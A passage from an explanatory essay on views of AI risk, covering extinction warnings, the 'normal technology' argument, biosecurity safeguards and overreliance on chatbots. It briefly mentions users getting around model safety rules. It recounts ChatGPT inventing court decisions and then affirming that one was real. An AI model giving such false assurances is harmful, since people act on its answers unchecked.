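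Companies may gain from making their products sound powerful, which is a good reason to ask for evidence beyond their own statements. It doesn't show that the warnings are false, since a company can profit from a true statement. The claim that warnings of extinction distract from other harms is easier to check. In late 2025, Americans' most common worries about AI were job loss, loss of the ability to think for oneself, misinformation, criminal use and surveillance. Warnings of extinction had evidently not stopped the public from worrying about these harms, though they might still have taken up legislators' time.

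### The argument for moderate alarm

A person can also accept that models are very capable and still expect the danger to be manageable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that AI will change society over decades, because companies, hospitals and courts take much longer to reorganize their work than researchers take to improve a model. They also distinguish a model's ability from the power people give it. A model may be able to plan a company's finances, for example, but people decide whether it can access the bank account.

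Against misuse, they prefer defenses at the point where an attack would do harm. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. They worry that restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

The biosecurity survey partly supports this position. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if companies that sell made-to-order genetic material had to check their customers and orders, and AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get around the safety rules. Narayanan and Kapoor favor defenses like the first measure, but are more doubtful about the second, which relies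 on controlling the model itself. The experts' estimate does not separate the effects of the two.

Hong and colleagues' result also fits the distinction between the information a model can provide and what people manage to do with it. But slow adoption is less reassuring about attackers than about hospitals, because criminals don't need a committee's approval to use new software, and a single success could be enough to cause serious harm.

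A METR (2026) post by one of the trial's researchers recommends that AI companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because trials and safeguards both take months. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. The advice makes sense for someone who thinks current models are fairly harmless but is unsure about the next ones.

### Trusting a chatbot too much

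The ELIZA effect is itself a risk, because people who overestimate a chatbot's understanding may act on its answers without checking them. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. A federal judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT said he had thought it was a kind of search engine, so he trusted it without believing it had a mind.

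Laboratory novices faced the same difficulty. Many used components that could not have worked, often after a model had recommended them. They didn't know enough biology to recognize which answers were wrong. Lasting awe of the models doesn't explain the mistakes, because the novices' opinion of them fell over the eight weeks. Warning such people that a chatbot is only a machine would help little, because they need some way to check its answers.

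A better chatbot can make this problem worse. Suppose an old one gets 30 of every 100 answers wrong, and its user, who has learned to check everything, catches 29 of the mistakes and misses one. A new one gets only two wrong, but its user has stopped checking and misses both. The second user saves a lot of time and may be right to accept the extra mistake when choosing a restaurant, but a doctor choosing a dose would be wrong to accept it.

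People may also be poor judges of how much they rely on AI. In the Public Record, about a third of people who didn't worry about becoming dependent on AI said that losing it tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with roughly a fifth of those who did worry. Heavy users may be less worried because AI has served them well, but they would have the most to lose if it failed or gave them bad advice.
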